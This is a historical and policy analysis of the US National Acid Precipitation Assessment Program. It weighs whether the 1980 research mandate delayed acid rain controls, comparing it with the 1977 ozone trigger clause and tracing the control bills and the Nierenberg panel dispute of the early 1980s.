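# The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program and whether commissioned research delays regulation

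## Acid rain, the 1980 research program and the charge of delay

Acid rain, or acid deposition, is acid that reaches the ground from the air in rain, snow, gases or particles. Most of it comes from burning coal and oil. In 1980 the United States Congress ordered a ten-year federal study of acid rain, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP). It passed no law to control acid rain until it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. Critics say the study served as a reason not to act. The strength of that charge depends partly on what scientists already knew when the study began.

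### How emissions acidify a lake

Power plants, smelters, furnaces and vehicles release sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which react with water, oxygen and oxidants in the air to form sulfuric and nitric acid. The acid comes down wet, in rain, snow and fog, or dry, as gases and particles. The wind can carry it hundreds of miles first, according to NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress*.

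Sulfur contributes more than nitrogen to the acid rain problem in eastern North America. *The Debate Over Acid Precipitation* (1981), a review by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, cites measurements in which sulfuric acid made up 62 percent of the acidity in precipitation and nitric acid 32 percent. Plants also take up much of the nitrogen as a nutrient, so less of it reaches the water. They take up less in spring, when frozen ground keeps snowmelt from reaching their roots.

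Chemists express acidity as pH, the negative base-ten logarithm of the concentration of hydrogen ions (pH = −log₁₀[H⁺]), so a fall of one unit means ten times as much acid. A neutral solution has a pH of 7. Rain in clean air would have a pH of about 5.6 because it absorbs carbon dioxide, and by convention only rain below that value counts as acidic. Rain at pH 4.0 holds about forty times as much acid as this clean-air baseline (10^1.6 ≈ 40). A map for 1976 to 1979 that GAO took from a joint US-Canadian group showed rain twenty times as acidic as the baseline over much of the northeastern United States and part of southeastern Canada, and forty times as acidic in a core area near New York City.

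The effect of acid rain on a lake depends on the lake's acid-neutralizing capacity, not just on the pH of the rain. This capacity, which older papers call alkalinity, is the amount of strong acid that a liter of water can absorb before its buffer runs out, measured in microequivalents. If acid deposition uses up 50 microequivalents per liter, a lake that started with 200 still has 150 and its pH barely moves, while a lake that started with 40 has nothing left and its pH drops steeply. Riordan, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official who managed part of the federal research, describes in *Acid Deposition* how the later national survey used this measure to choose which waters to study. The surveyors sampled regions with many waters below 400 microequivalents per liter, then followed a subset of lakes below 200 through the seasons.

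Most of a lake's buffer against acid comes from the surrounding ground. Limestone, marble and dolomite neutralize acid before it reaches the water. In the vulnerable parts of the Northeast and eastern Canada, the ground is thin, sandy soil over hard, insoluble bedrock, which neutralizes very little, so acid rain can affect two lakes quite differently even if both receive the same amount. Acid water also leaches aluminum out of the soil, and the aluminum itself harms fish. The evidence GAO collected indicated that failure to reproduce was a more common cause of decline than the sudden fish kills after a thaw, which drew the most attention. Fish produced fewer eggs, and their young did not develop normally.

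### Who emitted and who was harmed

Electric utilities emitted over 65 percent of American sulfur dioxide in 1978, most of it from coal. The plants clustered in the Ohio River basin, which includes Kentucky, most of West Virginia and large parts of Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Coal-fired plants in that basin produced 32 percent of the country's sulfur dioxide in the mid-1970s, according to GAO's review. They were older plants, exempt from the stricter federal limits on plants whose construction began after August 1971.

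The sensitive lakes were hundreds of miles downwind of the emissions, so any cut would cost one region money to benefit another region and Canada. According to Riordan, this divided Congress by region. Members from New England, New York, Minnesota and Wisconsin pressed for cuts, with some help from western states that had low-sulfur coal to sell. Members from midwestern states that mined high-sulfur coal opposed them. A Canadian Embassy official told GAO that his government attributed the dead lakes in Ontario to smelters in the province, not to American emissions, as newspapers had reported. The Canadian government was worried mostly about the damage American emissions would do in the future.

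### What scientists knew in 1980

The American evidence began at Hubbard Brook, an experimental forest in New Hampshire. In July 1963 the ecologist Gene Likens and his team collected a rain sample there that was about 100 times more acidic than they expected. "We wondered if it was some mistake we were making," Likens recalls in The World's *One of the largest 'test tubes' in science is an 8,000-acre forest* (2016). Cary Institute's *The Hubbard Brook Watershed Ecosystem Record* describes weekly measurements of rain and stream chemistry since 1963, the longest unbroken record of its kind. In 1972 Sweden, which had about twenty years of monitoring records, brought its own case on air pollution from abroad to a United Nations conference.

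In *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*, Janetos looks back on his years managing acid rain research at EPA and attributes the scientific consensus on lakes largely to the few places that had long data series.

By 1981 the two sides agreed on more than their rhetoric suggested. GAO reviewed the issue at the request of Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky, who wanted to know whether to regulate or wait for better science. One witness, an official of the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute, accepted that acid rain was falling, that it could cause serious ecological damage and that power plants might play a part. The institute had found that natural sources in most of the East emitted less than 1 percent as much sulfur as utilities and other industries did. GAO found a substantial, though not unanimous, consensus among scientists that acid precipitation was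 the main cause of acidification in the sensitive lakes.

In the essay *Acid Rain*, Kulp, a former director of NAPAP's research, calls the data available in the 1970s "minimal". That seems fair for forests and crops, but for lakes it is hard to reconcile with what the utilities' own scientists told GAO.

The largest gap in knowledge was the extent of lake acidification. Researchers had studied areas with known problems, such as the Adirondack Mountains and southern Ontario, and had found fewer than 180 lakes with an average pH below 5.0 in the northeastern United States and fewer than 100 in Canada. Nobody knew whether the thousands of other lakes were similar. In joint working groups that met from 1980, Canadian scientists wanted to extrapolate from the known lakes, arguing that soils and geology were similar across the region. The Americans refused because they thought that local smelters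 had affected many of those lakes and that soils varied too much within the region.

A dispute over a safe limit followed the same pattern. The Canadians proposed limiting wet sulfate deposition to 20 kilograms per hectare per year, because they had seen no acidic lakes below that level and had seen them where deposition exceeded 25 to 35. The Americans pointed to Scandinavian lakes that might be acidic at 10, and asked instead for an estimate of how many lakes would be acidic at each of several levels between 10 and 40. The American position was statistically sounder, but it required data that nobody began to collect until the national lake survey of 1984.

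Scientists knew much less about forests. Most of the evidence came from laboratory experiments that exposed seedlings and leaves to simulated acid rain. One report on fifteen years of field work in West Germany described acid deposition that released aluminum in the soil and killed small roots, but its author claimed only that North Americans should check for the same effects. *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface* (Peterson and Shriner, 2004) dates NAPAP's forest program to 1985, halfway through the decade. Studies of buildings and metals rarely separated the effects of acid rain from those of other pollution, and a US-Canadian group found no clear evidence of harm to human health.

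It was also unclear which sources harmed which lakes. One analyst whom GAO quoted thought that any estimate of a single plant's contribution to rain hundreds of kilometers away would probably be wrong by a factor of 10, and perhaps 100. Models that pooled the emissions of whole regions looked more promising, but they covered only sulfur and were tuned to annual averages. A scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory added that cutting emissions might not reduce acid proportionally if some catalyst, and not the supply of sulfur dioxide, limited how fast the gas turned into acid in rainwater.

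Field data gave a strong hint about where the sulfate came from. New York State officials found high sulfate levels in rural areas when the air had drifted slowly over the industrial Midwest, and much lower levels when it had crossed no industrial region in the previous 600 miles. But reports for the Department of Energy argued that local oil burning could explain a good part of the acid in the Adirondacks. Janetos writes that by the mid-1980s there was very little debate left about the source of the excess sulfate. A legislator in 1980 could not have been so sure, and had no figure for what a given cut in emissions would achieve.

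### The research program

The federal program started with President Jimmy Carter, who on 2 August 1979 told nine agencies and offices to plan joint research, for which he sought [$10 million a year] (Carter 1979, *Memorandum From the President on the Acid Rain Research Program*). Congress put a ten-year program into law with the Acid Precipitation Act of June 1980. The Department of Agriculture, EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration jointly chaired the task force in charge, which drew on twelve federal agencies and four national laboratories.

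The figure of $10 million for Carter comes from Carolina Knowledge Center's *Acid Rain*, written the following year. Congress was more cautious at first. The US Code's *Acid Precipitation Program and Carbon Dioxide Study* lists $5 million for planning and a ceiling of $45 million for the next nine years unless later acts raised it, which they did. GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987) reports funding of about $17 million in fiscal 1982, about $86 million in fiscal 1987 and $304 million over the six years, about 60 percent of it from EPA.

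Reason's *No Pap* (1990) puts the program's spending over the whole decade at $500 million, and Bangor Daily News' *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster* puts it at $537 million. Other published totals are near $600 million. Neither article includes a breakdown, so the reason for the differences is partly a guess, but rounding and different cut-off dates would account for most of them. If spending had stayed at the 1987 rate, GAO's total would have reached about $475 million by the end of fiscal 1989 and $560 million a year later.

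| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 1979 | Carter orders a federal acid rain research program |
| 30 June 1980 | The Acid Precipitation Act becomes law |
| 5 August 1980 | The United States and Canada agree to negotiate a treaty on air pollution across their border |
| 1982 | The talks with Canada break down; NAPAP issues its research plan |
| 1984 | The national survey of lakes and streams begins |
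| 1985 | NAPAP misses the date for its first assessment and hires a director of research |
| 17 September 1987 | NAPAP releases its interim assessment |
| 1990 | NAPAP presents its final findings; Congress amends the Clean Air Act |

### Three forms of the charge

The claim that a study delayed regulation can mean that politicians ordered it to postpone action (delay by intent), that they later cited it as a reason to wait (delay by use), or that action came later because of it (delay by effect). Each meaning needs different evidence, and one can be true without the others. For example, opponents of controls can exploit a study that its sponsors ordered in good faith, and a study ordered to stall regulation can hasten a law.

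The charge of intentional delay concerns motives in 1979 and 1980. Good evidence for it would be private papers that state the aim, or a control bill that its sponsors gave up in exchange for research. Carter's memorandum is weak evidence either way, because a president who wanted to stall would be unlikely to say so in a public document. He called existing knowledge "inadequate for determining what kinds of controls would best mitigate the problems", which is a reason to postpone controls. But he also called acid rain a major global environmental problem and asked for annual recommendations, which would be odd if he wanted the issue ignored.

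Delay by use is the easiest form to check, since speeches, testimony and votes are on record. Riordan reports that opponents of new controls, including President Ronald Reagan, wanted to "do more research before making a decision", and that Reagan and his supporters in Congress regarded investment in research as the rational choice. Blaming the program itself, though, would require evidence that people cited NAPAP and its unfinished work. General appeals to uncertainty are not enough, because they predate the program. GAO's review quotes a National Coal Association spokesman who told a Senate committee in May 1980, a month before the Act became law, that "much more work remains to be done" on damage to plants.

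Delay by effect is a claim about what would have happened without the study, and it is by far the hardest to establish. It requires some reason to think that a control bill would have passed before 1990 without NAPAP. Such a reason might be that some members' votes depended on the missing findings, or that a bill failed by a margin those members could have closed. If regional interests and a hostile president would have blocked every bill anyway, opponents may have cited the study constantly without delaying anything. The research could even have hastened regulation. NAPAP (2010) describes the research of the 1980s as culminating in Title IV, the acid rain part of the 1990 amendments. A program's account of its own influence deserves some discount, but a test of delay by effect has to allow for this possibility.

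## What the 1980 Act ordered and what it left out

The Acid Precipitation Act is short, and nearly all of it concerns research, but its stated aims also include cutting emissions. Under the purpose clause, as printed in the U.S. Code (1994), the program was to identify the causes of acid precipitation, evaluate its effects and, based on the results, "take action to the extent necessary and practicable" to limit or eliminate the emissions responsible and to remedy the harm. Read alone, the clause could suggest that Congress had promised controls as soon as the research was complete.

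Under Section 705(b), nothing in the Act grants "any new regulatory authority", alters the authority that agencies already had or creates new criteria for using it. The purpose clause allows action only "to the extent consistent with existing law". EPA therefore had the same powers after June 1980 as before. Congress did not name an official who had to cut emissions, specify a level of damage that would require cuts or set a deadline. But because Section 705(b) also left existing powers intact, a utility could not argue that Congress had suspended them until the scientists finished.

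The findings at the start of the Act are also cautious. In all six, Congress wrote that acid precipitation "could" cause some kind of harm, whether to waters, crops, wildlife, buildings, health or places far from the source. By contrast, in the acid rain title of 1990, *42 USC 7651*, Congress set a cut of ten million tons a year in sulfur dioxide emissions from 1980 levels and declared that controls on power plants should begin "without delay".

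### The plan, the task force and the reports

The 1980 Act's detailed orders concern a research plan, which had to include fourteen items. Among them were a national network to monitor acid rain, models of how pollutants travel, the location of sensitive areas, and dose-response functions, which give the damage to expect from a given amount of acid. The plan also had to include economic assessments of the damage and of the technologies that might reduce it. A draft was due within six months, followed by sixty days for public comment. The final plan was due forty-five days after that, in about mid-April 1981, but NAPAP issued it in 1982.

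The task force included the agencies, the national laboratories and four members chosen by the President. The head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) directed the research. He had limited power over the agencies doing it, because the Act did not let the task force override any law that set an agency's appropriations, contracting rules or duties.

Under the Act, Congress could have received a proposal for controls in the second or third year and acted on it, without waiting ten years. The task force had to report to the President and Congress by 15 January every year, and one of the fourteen items was to make "periodic recommendations" about what Congress and the agencies should do to alleviate acid rain. The Act did not call for a final report. Its weakness was that the annual duty covered only "such recommendations as are developed", so a task force that developed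 none would still have complied.

The same title of the law also ordered a study of carbon dioxide. The National Academy of Sciences, a body outside the government, was to produce the report within three years, and no official could review or clear the Academy's contribution first. But the recommendations Congress required all concerned further research. The acid rain task force had to consider action, but it consisted largely of officials who answered to the President, and the Act did not protect its reports from such review.

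### Why the program sat in an energy law

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, sponsored the acid rain title. Moynihan (2000), in *The Acid Deposition and Ozone Control Act of 1999 and EPA's Analysis*, recalled that he had introduced it in 1979 to address a "knowledge deficit". In a speech in the Congressional Record (1996), he described the aim as finding out "What is this?" without panic, at $5 million a year for ten years. He had no obvious reason to stall, since his state contained the Adirondack lakes and stood to gain from controls on midwestern power plants, and he helped write Title IV in 1990.

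Moynihan's recollections are limited as evidence. He gave them sixteen and twenty years later, and the 1996 version wrongly says the Act directed EPA to do the study, when it put NOAA's administrator in charge. He also believed in learning first, and in *Acid precipitation and scientific fallout* he defended NAPAP on the ground that environmental policy should rest on facts about costs and benefits. Someone with that view may sincerely prefer to postpone a decision, but even if Moynihan was sincere, that would not show why his colleagues let the bill through.

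The acid rain title was part of a much larger energy bill, which Senator William Proxmire had introduced in April 1979. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Security Act* (1980), the bill's main purpose was to replace imported oil with domestic synthetic fuel, with goals of at least 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The *Report of the Committee on Legislation* (1981), in the *Energy Law Journal*, places acid rain and carbon dioxide in Title VII, between geothermal energy and the national oil reserve. The House approved the final text by 317 to 93 on 26 June 1980, according to the roll-call database Voteview's *Key Vote 96th Congress > House > Vote 1008* (1980). Because members voted on the whole package, the result shows almost nothing about what they thought of acid rain.

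*Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill 1997), a critique of an earlier comparison between acid rain and ozone research, traces the program to a proposal that the White House Council on Environmental Quality requested in 1978. The request predates the energy plan Carter announced in mid-July 1979, which would substitute American coal for foreign oil (Environmental Law Reporter 1980). His acid rain memorandum followed the plan by about two weeks, together with a message to Congress on the environment, and this timing could suggest that the research was meant to placate environmentalists. *President Carter's Environmental Message Stresses Resource Conservation, Fudges on Energy Production* (Environmental Law Reporter 1980) notes that some observers saw the timing of the message as an attempt to win back environmentalists worried by the energy plan, but it also describes the message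 as the result of months of work by the Council.

The wording of Title VII suggests a more ordinary explanation, that Congress was asking about the side effects of its own energy program. The Academy's study was to cover carbon dioxide from the "coal-conversion and related synthetic fuels activities authorized in this Act". The acid rain provisions contain no such phrase, but the same reasoning applies because burning more coal would produce more acid.

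People who wanted regulation also wanted the research. In 1979 the House voted on an amendment to give EPA $6 million to study the causes and effects of acid rain. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scores members of Congress on their votes, argued in *Groundwater Contamination and Acid Rain* (1979) that such research would help EPA write effective rules, with data "that would hold up in court". Carter likewise told his committee to find ways to use the results in agency planning and decisions.

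The strongest evidence about Carter's own intentions is the memorandum that opened the talks with Canada on 5 August 1980, five weeks after the Act became law. In the text Riordan quotes, the two governments called acid rain an "already serious problem" and said the best protection was to reduce pollution. They told their scientists to report by January 1982, using the information already available. Carter would have had little reason to sign the memorandum if he had meant to use the ten-year program to postpone cuts.

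### The vote on coal plants in June 1980

Carter was less willing to restrict emissions when doing so conflicted with his energy policy. On 24 June 1980, six days before the Act became law, the Senate debated a separate bill to convert 80 power plants from oil to coal with $3.6 billion in federal grants and loans. Most of the plants were in the Northeast. Senator George Mitchell of Maine cited EPA estimates that the conversions would add 285,000 tons of sulfur oxides and 155,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and would increase acid deposition in New England by 16 percent (Congressional Record, 1980).

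Mitchell and Robert Stafford, a Republican from Vermont, offered an amendment to hold sulfur emissions from the plants at their current level and keep the rise in nitrogen oxides as small as practicable. A plant could comply by buying low-sulfur coal, washing its coal, cleaning up another source nearby or installing scrubbers, devices that remove sulfur dioxide from the smoke. If a plant installed them, federal grants would pay 75 percent of its total conversion costs instead of 25 percent. The Congressional Research Service estimated the added cost at between $670 million and about $2.4 billion, depending on how many plants chose scrubbers.

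Senator Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts had a rival amendment, which Stafford said would let the air become "somewhat dirtier". The League of Conservation Voters' *Clean Air* (1980) describes it more generously, as a guarantee against any increase in pollution. The Senate killed it 63 to 31, with the Carter administration's support.

The senators disagreed about how much pollution the conversions would cause. EPA had estimated that the administration's original proposal would add 330,000 tons of sulfur a year, while the Department of Energy had estimated 128,000. Both estimates started from the plants' actual emissions. EPA assumed that after conversion each plant would emit as much as its state allowed. The Energy Department assumed 80 percent of that amount, then subtracted a third for pollution that would fall at sea. EPA objected that the same share of the existing pollution already fell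 at sea, so the adjustment hid the percentage increase over land. Stafford claimed that the White House had "apparently muzzled" EPA's administrator after he gave the 16 percent figure.

This was a refusal to limit acid rain, and supporters of the delay charge could fairly cite it. But the opponents' arguments were about energy, and none depended on a study. J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who moved to kill the Tsongas amendment, challenged Mitchell over the number of plants and the emissions EPA had assumed for each. Mitchell and Stafford answered objections about cost, electricity prices and slower conversions. In June 1980 a two-to-one majority was willing to reject emission limits openly, so it had little need of a research program as a pretext.

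The amendments also applied only to plants that were switching fuel, not to the old coal plants of the Ohio basin, so the vote was not on acid rain as a whole. *Committee on Coal Conversion* (1981), also in the *Energy Law Journal*, reports that John Dingell's House bill tied much of its aid to pollution controls but received no hearings, and that the House committee sent no utility conversion bill to the floor.

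It would be easier to believe that the research was meant to delay regulation if someone had given up a control bill in exchange for Title VII, but neither of Moynihan's speeches mentions such a trade. The legislative history supports the weaker claim that Congress and Carter were willing to fund research on acid rain at a time when they would not let acid rain interfere with burning coal.

### The ozone clause of 1977

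Three years earlier, Congress had passed a law that tied research to action much more closely than the 1980 Act did. It concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper arguing that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, where it shields the earth from ultraviolet light.

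Congress held its first hearings within six months. In 1975 a White House task force called CFCs "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended that agencies start writing rules if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its view. But the Justice Department found that no agency had jurisdiction over aerosols in industry or the automotive business, although existing laws let various agencies regulate CFCs in pesticides, foods, cosmetics and other consumer products.

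In June 1975 Congress made research on the upper atmosphere part of NASA's mission. Like the later acid rain Act, that law did not explicitly link findings to rules. Congress added the link in the Clean Air Act amendments of August 1977. Section 157(b) required the EPA administrator to regulate any substance or activity that in his judgment "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere, if the effect might reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. A clause that obliges an agency to act once a stated finding is made is a trigger. Congress deliberately set a low standard for this one, requiring only a reasonable expectation of harm, not proof that harm had occurred.

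In December 1978, EPA and other agencies imposed the first American controls on CFCs by banning nonessential uses, mainly in aerosols. They acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act and the food and drug law, not the trigger. Manufacturers already had substitutes for the banned uses. The trigger mattered for uses that were harder to replace, such as refrigeration.

EPA made something close to the required finding on 7 October 1980, when it published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, the first formal step toward a rule. The administrator acknowledged the danger of CFCs in the notice and called for an immediate freeze on production. Ronald Reagan won the presidency a month later, and Anne Gorsuch, his choice to run EPA, did not want to continue the rulemaking.

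Representative Thomas Luken of Ohio and Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas then proposed an amendment to remove the trigger, so that EPA would research ozone with no criterion for action. This would have made the ozone clause much like the Acid Precipitation Act. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences report helped their case by putting the threat somewhat lower than earlier estimates. Stafford, who had also tried to limit emissions from converted coal plants, led the successful effort to block the amendment.

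With the clause intact, EPA did nothing for about three years. In May 1983 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, told EPA it would sue, arguing that the scientific conclusions in the agency's 1980 notice obliged it to regulate. Some at EPA wanted to withdraw the notice, but a court could have reviewed the withdrawal, and the agency would have needed evidence that CFCs would not endanger health or welfare. Several EPA scientists refused to make that argument. EPA dropped the idea in September 1983.

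The agency still issued no rule, and NRDC filed its suit in November 1984. Lee Thomas, who took over EPA early the next year, agreed to negotiate, and the two sides settled in December 1985. EPA promised more research on regulation, a series of assessment workshops and support for the Vienna Convention, the international agreement on ozone. It did not promise to limit CFCs. The Montreal Protocol set binding international limits in 1987, and EPA proposed its rule to carry them out that December.

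Just over ten years passed between the ozone clause and the proposed rule, about as long as between the acid rain Act and the 1990 law. But the clause changed the effect of uncertainty. An official who wanted to wait on acid rain could point to unanswered questions, while one who wanted to wait on ozone after 1980 needed evidence of safety to get out of a legal duty, and the unanswered questions made that evidence hard to find.

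### Better management or a better law

The political scientist W. H. Lambright compared the ozone and acid rain research programs in 1995 and concluded that the "principal difference" between them "lay with the management" (quoted in Pielke and Betsill). In his view, NASA led the ozone work skillfully, built a network of scientists and officials, and gave policymakers research they could use, while acid rain research lacked such leadership.

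Pielke and Betsill reply that Lambright overlooked the law. NASA was one of several agencies doing the research, and the 1977 clause connected the agencies' findings to decisions. They also dispute his view that the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole brought EPA back to the issue. Joe Farman and his colleagues published that discovery in May 1985, six months after NRDC sued and after Thomas had agreed to talk.

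Given the dates, the ozone hole cannot explain why EPA started to negotiate, but it may still have mattered afterwards. The settlement came seven months after Farman's paper and the Montreal Protocol two years after it, and a United Nations official told Pielke and Betsill that the talks before 1985 were much less urgent than those that led to Montreal. Pielke and Betsill point out that EPA's proposed rule of 1987 assumed no connection between CFCs and the hole, but that was a cautious assumption in a legal document and is poor evidence of what moved the governments. They make only a modest claim for the lawsuit, that without the legal duty it is "plausible" that the Reagan administration could have kept the United States out of the negotiations.

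Their account of acid rain is less convincing. They argue that the 1980 Act and NAPAP's original task groups "arguably" created a process for turning research into policy, but that the program then neglected its policy analysis and nobody sued to enforce the law as NRDC had done. They think poor management made the problem worse but was not its root cause. They mention the Act's call for action but leave out section 705(b).

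That omission matters, because the two laws gave a plaintiff very different things to ask for.

| | Ozone clause, 1977 | Acid Precipitation Act, 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that requires action | Harm to health or welfare "may reasonably be anticipated" | None |
| Duty that follows | EPA must regulate | The task force reports any recommendations it develops |
| New power to regulate | Yes | No, under section 705(b) |
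| Most that a lawsuit could win | A rule | A research plan and annual reports |

Pielke and Betsill are right that the Act required economic assessments and regular advice, and that an outsider might have sued to get them. But a group that won such a case would have received only a document, which Congress could have ignored. The Act called for research to inform recommendations but did not require controls in response to any finding, so nobody could have invoked it the way NRDC invoked the ozone clause.

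The difference would have mattered as early as 1981. According to Riordan, many scientists were by then satisfied that acid deposition was acidifying lakes, and the main unknown was how many lakes were at risk. A clause with the 1977 wording would not have required that number. It would have required only a reasonable anticipation of harm to public welfare, and the evidence in 1981 arguably met that standard.

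Congress might not have passed such a clause for acid rain, or kept it. Pielke and Betsill list other things that made ozone easier to regulate. A few large companies produced the CFCs, effective substitutes became available, and researchers, agencies and environmental groups coordinated well. Acid rain involved many utilities and coal mines, and it set regions against each other. Pielke and Betsill also concede that the ozone clause survived only because Luken and Bentsen lacked the votes to repeal it. The Senate had refused by 63 to 31 to limit new pollution from 80 converted plants, so it probably would not have defended a rule that threatened the old ones. Strong opposition may therefore explain both why acid rain had no such clause and why controls took so long, which makes it difficult to credit the ozone result to the wording of the law alone, or to NASA's management.

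## How research was used as an argument against control bills, 1981 to 1988

The 1980 Act gave no one new power to cut emissions, so supporters of acid rain controls needed another law. GAO's *An Analysis of Issues Concerning "Acid Rain"* (1984) explains that the Clean Air Act dealt with concentrations of pollutants near their sources, so Congress would have to add to it or reorient it to control acid rain. *An Acid Reign*, an article by Oran in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, reports that about two dozen acid rain bills were pending in March 1984 and that nearly all of them would have cut sulfur dioxide.

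### The main bills and who would have paid

In 1981 George Mitchell, who had tried to limit emissions from converted coal plants the year before, proposed cutting sulfur dioxide emissions by ten million tons a year in the eastern half of the country. In 1982 the Senate environment committee settled on a smaller cut, in a bill drafted by its chairman, Robert Stafford. Two Democrats, Henry Waxman of California and Gerry Sikorski of Minnesota, introduced the first version of the main House bill in June 1983. The economist Crandall compares the two bills in *An Acid Test for Congress?*, an article from late 1984.

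| | Senate committee bill (S. 3041) | Waxman-Sikorski bill (H.R. 5314) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in sulfur dioxide | 8 million tons a year by 1995, plus about 1.5 million from holding plants to existing state limits | 10 million tons a year below 1980 levels |
| How states would share the cut | By agreement among governors or, failing that, by a formula | By a formula, with scrubbers at the fifty dirtiest plants |
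| Who would pay | Customers of the utilities that made the cuts | Electricity users in 48 states, through a tax covering 90 percent of the cost of the scrubbers |
| Where it stopped | The committee approved it, but the Senate did not pass it | A House subcommittee rejected it in May 1984 |

Under either bill, more than half of the cuts would have come from eight midwestern states, whose utilities would have had to cut their sulfur dioxide emissions by about two-thirds. The Senate bill would also have hurt the states' coal mines, since many utilities would have switched to low-sulfur coal. The consulting firm ICF estimated that Ohio, Indiana and Illinois would lose 55 percent of their future coal production.

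The House bill gave those mines some protection, because a plant with a scrubber can go on burning high-sulfur coal. But scrubbers made the program more expensive, so Waxman and Sikorski proposed spreading the expense by helping to pay for them with a tax of one mill, a tenth of a cent, on each kilowatt-hour of non-nuclear power. Even with that subsidy, electricity rates in coal states such as Ohio and Kentucky would have risen by 8 to 10 percent on average. The tax also gave western members a reason to vote no, since their constituents would have paid to clean up midwestern plants for the benefit of eastern lakes.

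Crandall used a regression to examine what determined each state's share of the cuts. If the sponsors had designed the bills mainly to protect lakes, states close to New York and New England should have faced the strictest limits. He found no significant relationship between distance and strictness in either bill, but in the Senate bill, states with members on the committee received significantly easier terms.

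That may have cost the House bill its majority. The subcommittee rejected it by 10 votes to 9, and a congressman from Ohio cast the deciding vote. Crandall attributed the deadlock almost entirely to cost and regional differences, and suggested that some midwestern members might have accepted controls if northeastern members had asked more of their own utilities. He thought that public concern about acid rain had outrun the science, but also that Congress would struggle to agree on a bill even if the experts were unanimous.

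### The scientific advice to cut emissions

Congress and the White House had scientific advice in favor of controls by 1981, when a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, called the evidence "disturbing enough to merit prompt tightening of restrictions on atmospheric emissions". The Reagan administration rejected that conclusion. In 1982 the White House science office set up its own panel, under William Nierenberg, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, to review the work of the joint US-Canadian groups.

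Nierenberg's panel also recommended cuts. In a June 1983 statement quoted by Oran, it called for steps "now" that would produce "meaningful reductions" in sulfur emissions, beginning with the most cost-effective. Without claiming that the science was complete, its members argued that the accumulated damage might become irreversible if the country waited for definite knowledge. They were especially worried about soil microorganisms that break down natural waste, because nobody yet knew how acid affected them. Nierenberg said "you're not going to sit around and wait 20 years" to confirm this risk.

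The panel recommended staged control, with a first round of cuts made immediately and later rounds set after more research. It treated uncertainty about permanent damage as a reason to start early, whereas uncertainty was usually cited as a reason to wait.

Five days later the National Research Council reported on whether a cut in sulfur dioxide would produce a proportional cut in acid rain, a question that had been open in 1980. It found "no evidence for strong nonlinearity" in the relationship. EPRI Journal's *Acid Rain Research* (1983), a special issue from the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute, accepts that halving emissions east of the Mississippi could therefore come close to halving sulfate deposition there. But the Council's result applied to the region as a whole, and the institute pointed out that nobody could promise a specific reduction in the Adirondacks.

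### The dispute over the Nierenberg report

Nierenberg's final report came out in August 1984, and several members of his panel protested that someone had changed it without their approval. The historians Oreskes and Conway argue in *Difference between interim and final acid-rain reports* (2010) that Nierenberg worked with the White House science office to weaken the report. They give a longer account in their book *Merchants of Doubt*.

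In their telling, the editing began with the press release of June 1983. The science office removed two paragraphs on long-term damage and reordered the rest, so that the release opened with existing pollution controls rather than the problem of sulfur emissions. In 1984 George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, told Nierenberg what to change in the report's executive summary, and Nierenberg made the changes. Kenneth Rahn, an atmospheric chemist on the panel, wrote that "tampered with" might not be too strong a description. Gene Likens of Hubbard Brook, also a member, called the meddling "less than honest".

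The book also describes a dissenter, the physicist Fred Singer, whom the White House had suggested for the panel. In September 1983 Singer wrote to the chairman of a House committee that the data did not support the panel's testimony. According to a passage reproduced by LitCharts, the letter made it look as if scientists seriously disagreed, when the panel had split 8 to 1. Singer's chapter on the economics of control, which the panel had refused to endorse, became a signed appendix to the final report. Yet his own 1983 draft recommendation had proposed cheaply removing a "meaningful" share of the pollution and watching the results before doing more, whereas the administration ordered no cuts.

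Kastens (2011), *In which I encounter a "Merchant Of Doubt"*, is an essay by a geoscientist who earned her doctorate at Scripps while Nierenberg was director and who found the book's case fairly compelling. Nierenberg's son defended him in a comment on the essay. He called the "mess" over the executive summary unfortunate, but pointed out that the science office had announced the panel's call for immediate cuts a year earlier, that his father had defended it in the press, and that the final report still called for cuts. Oreskes and Conway had already answered a similar defense from Nierenberg's relatives, objecting that it relied on a newspaper quotation about the interim report.

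Both accounts could be largely right, since an editor can soften a summary without removing its recommendation. The editing cannot have directly swayed the House subcommittee, because its members voted three months before the final report came out, and they had known about the panel's advice for almost a year. The delay in publication may have mattered more. Likens wrote that the panel had authorized its version in the spring, so a prompt release might have given the bill's supporters a new White House report to cite before the vote.

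### Ruckelshaus's plan and the research budget

For its first two years, the Reagan administration declined to take a position on acid rain, saying that scientists had not done enough research. The two reports of June 1983 made that argument harder to defend. EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus promised action by 1 August. In mid-October he told a conference that there was no hope of quick action because a cabinet council had twice vetoed his proposals.

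The last plan he proposed would have cut sulfur dioxide by 3.4 million tons, about a third of the reduction in the Waxman-Sikorski bill, and cost $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Oran reports that David Stockman, the budget director, said even this was too expensive and would cost taxpayers "$5000 a fish". Stockman was objecting to the plan's price and not asking for a better count of damaged lakes, though such a count might have changed his arithmetic.

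In February 1984, Ruckelshaus was the first witness at four days of Senate hearings on acid rain. According to a summary of *Acid Rain, 1984* (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, 1984), he defended the administration's view that current scientific knowledge did not warrant more controls on sulfur. He said the administration wanted a scientific assessment of the risk before deciding who should manage it.

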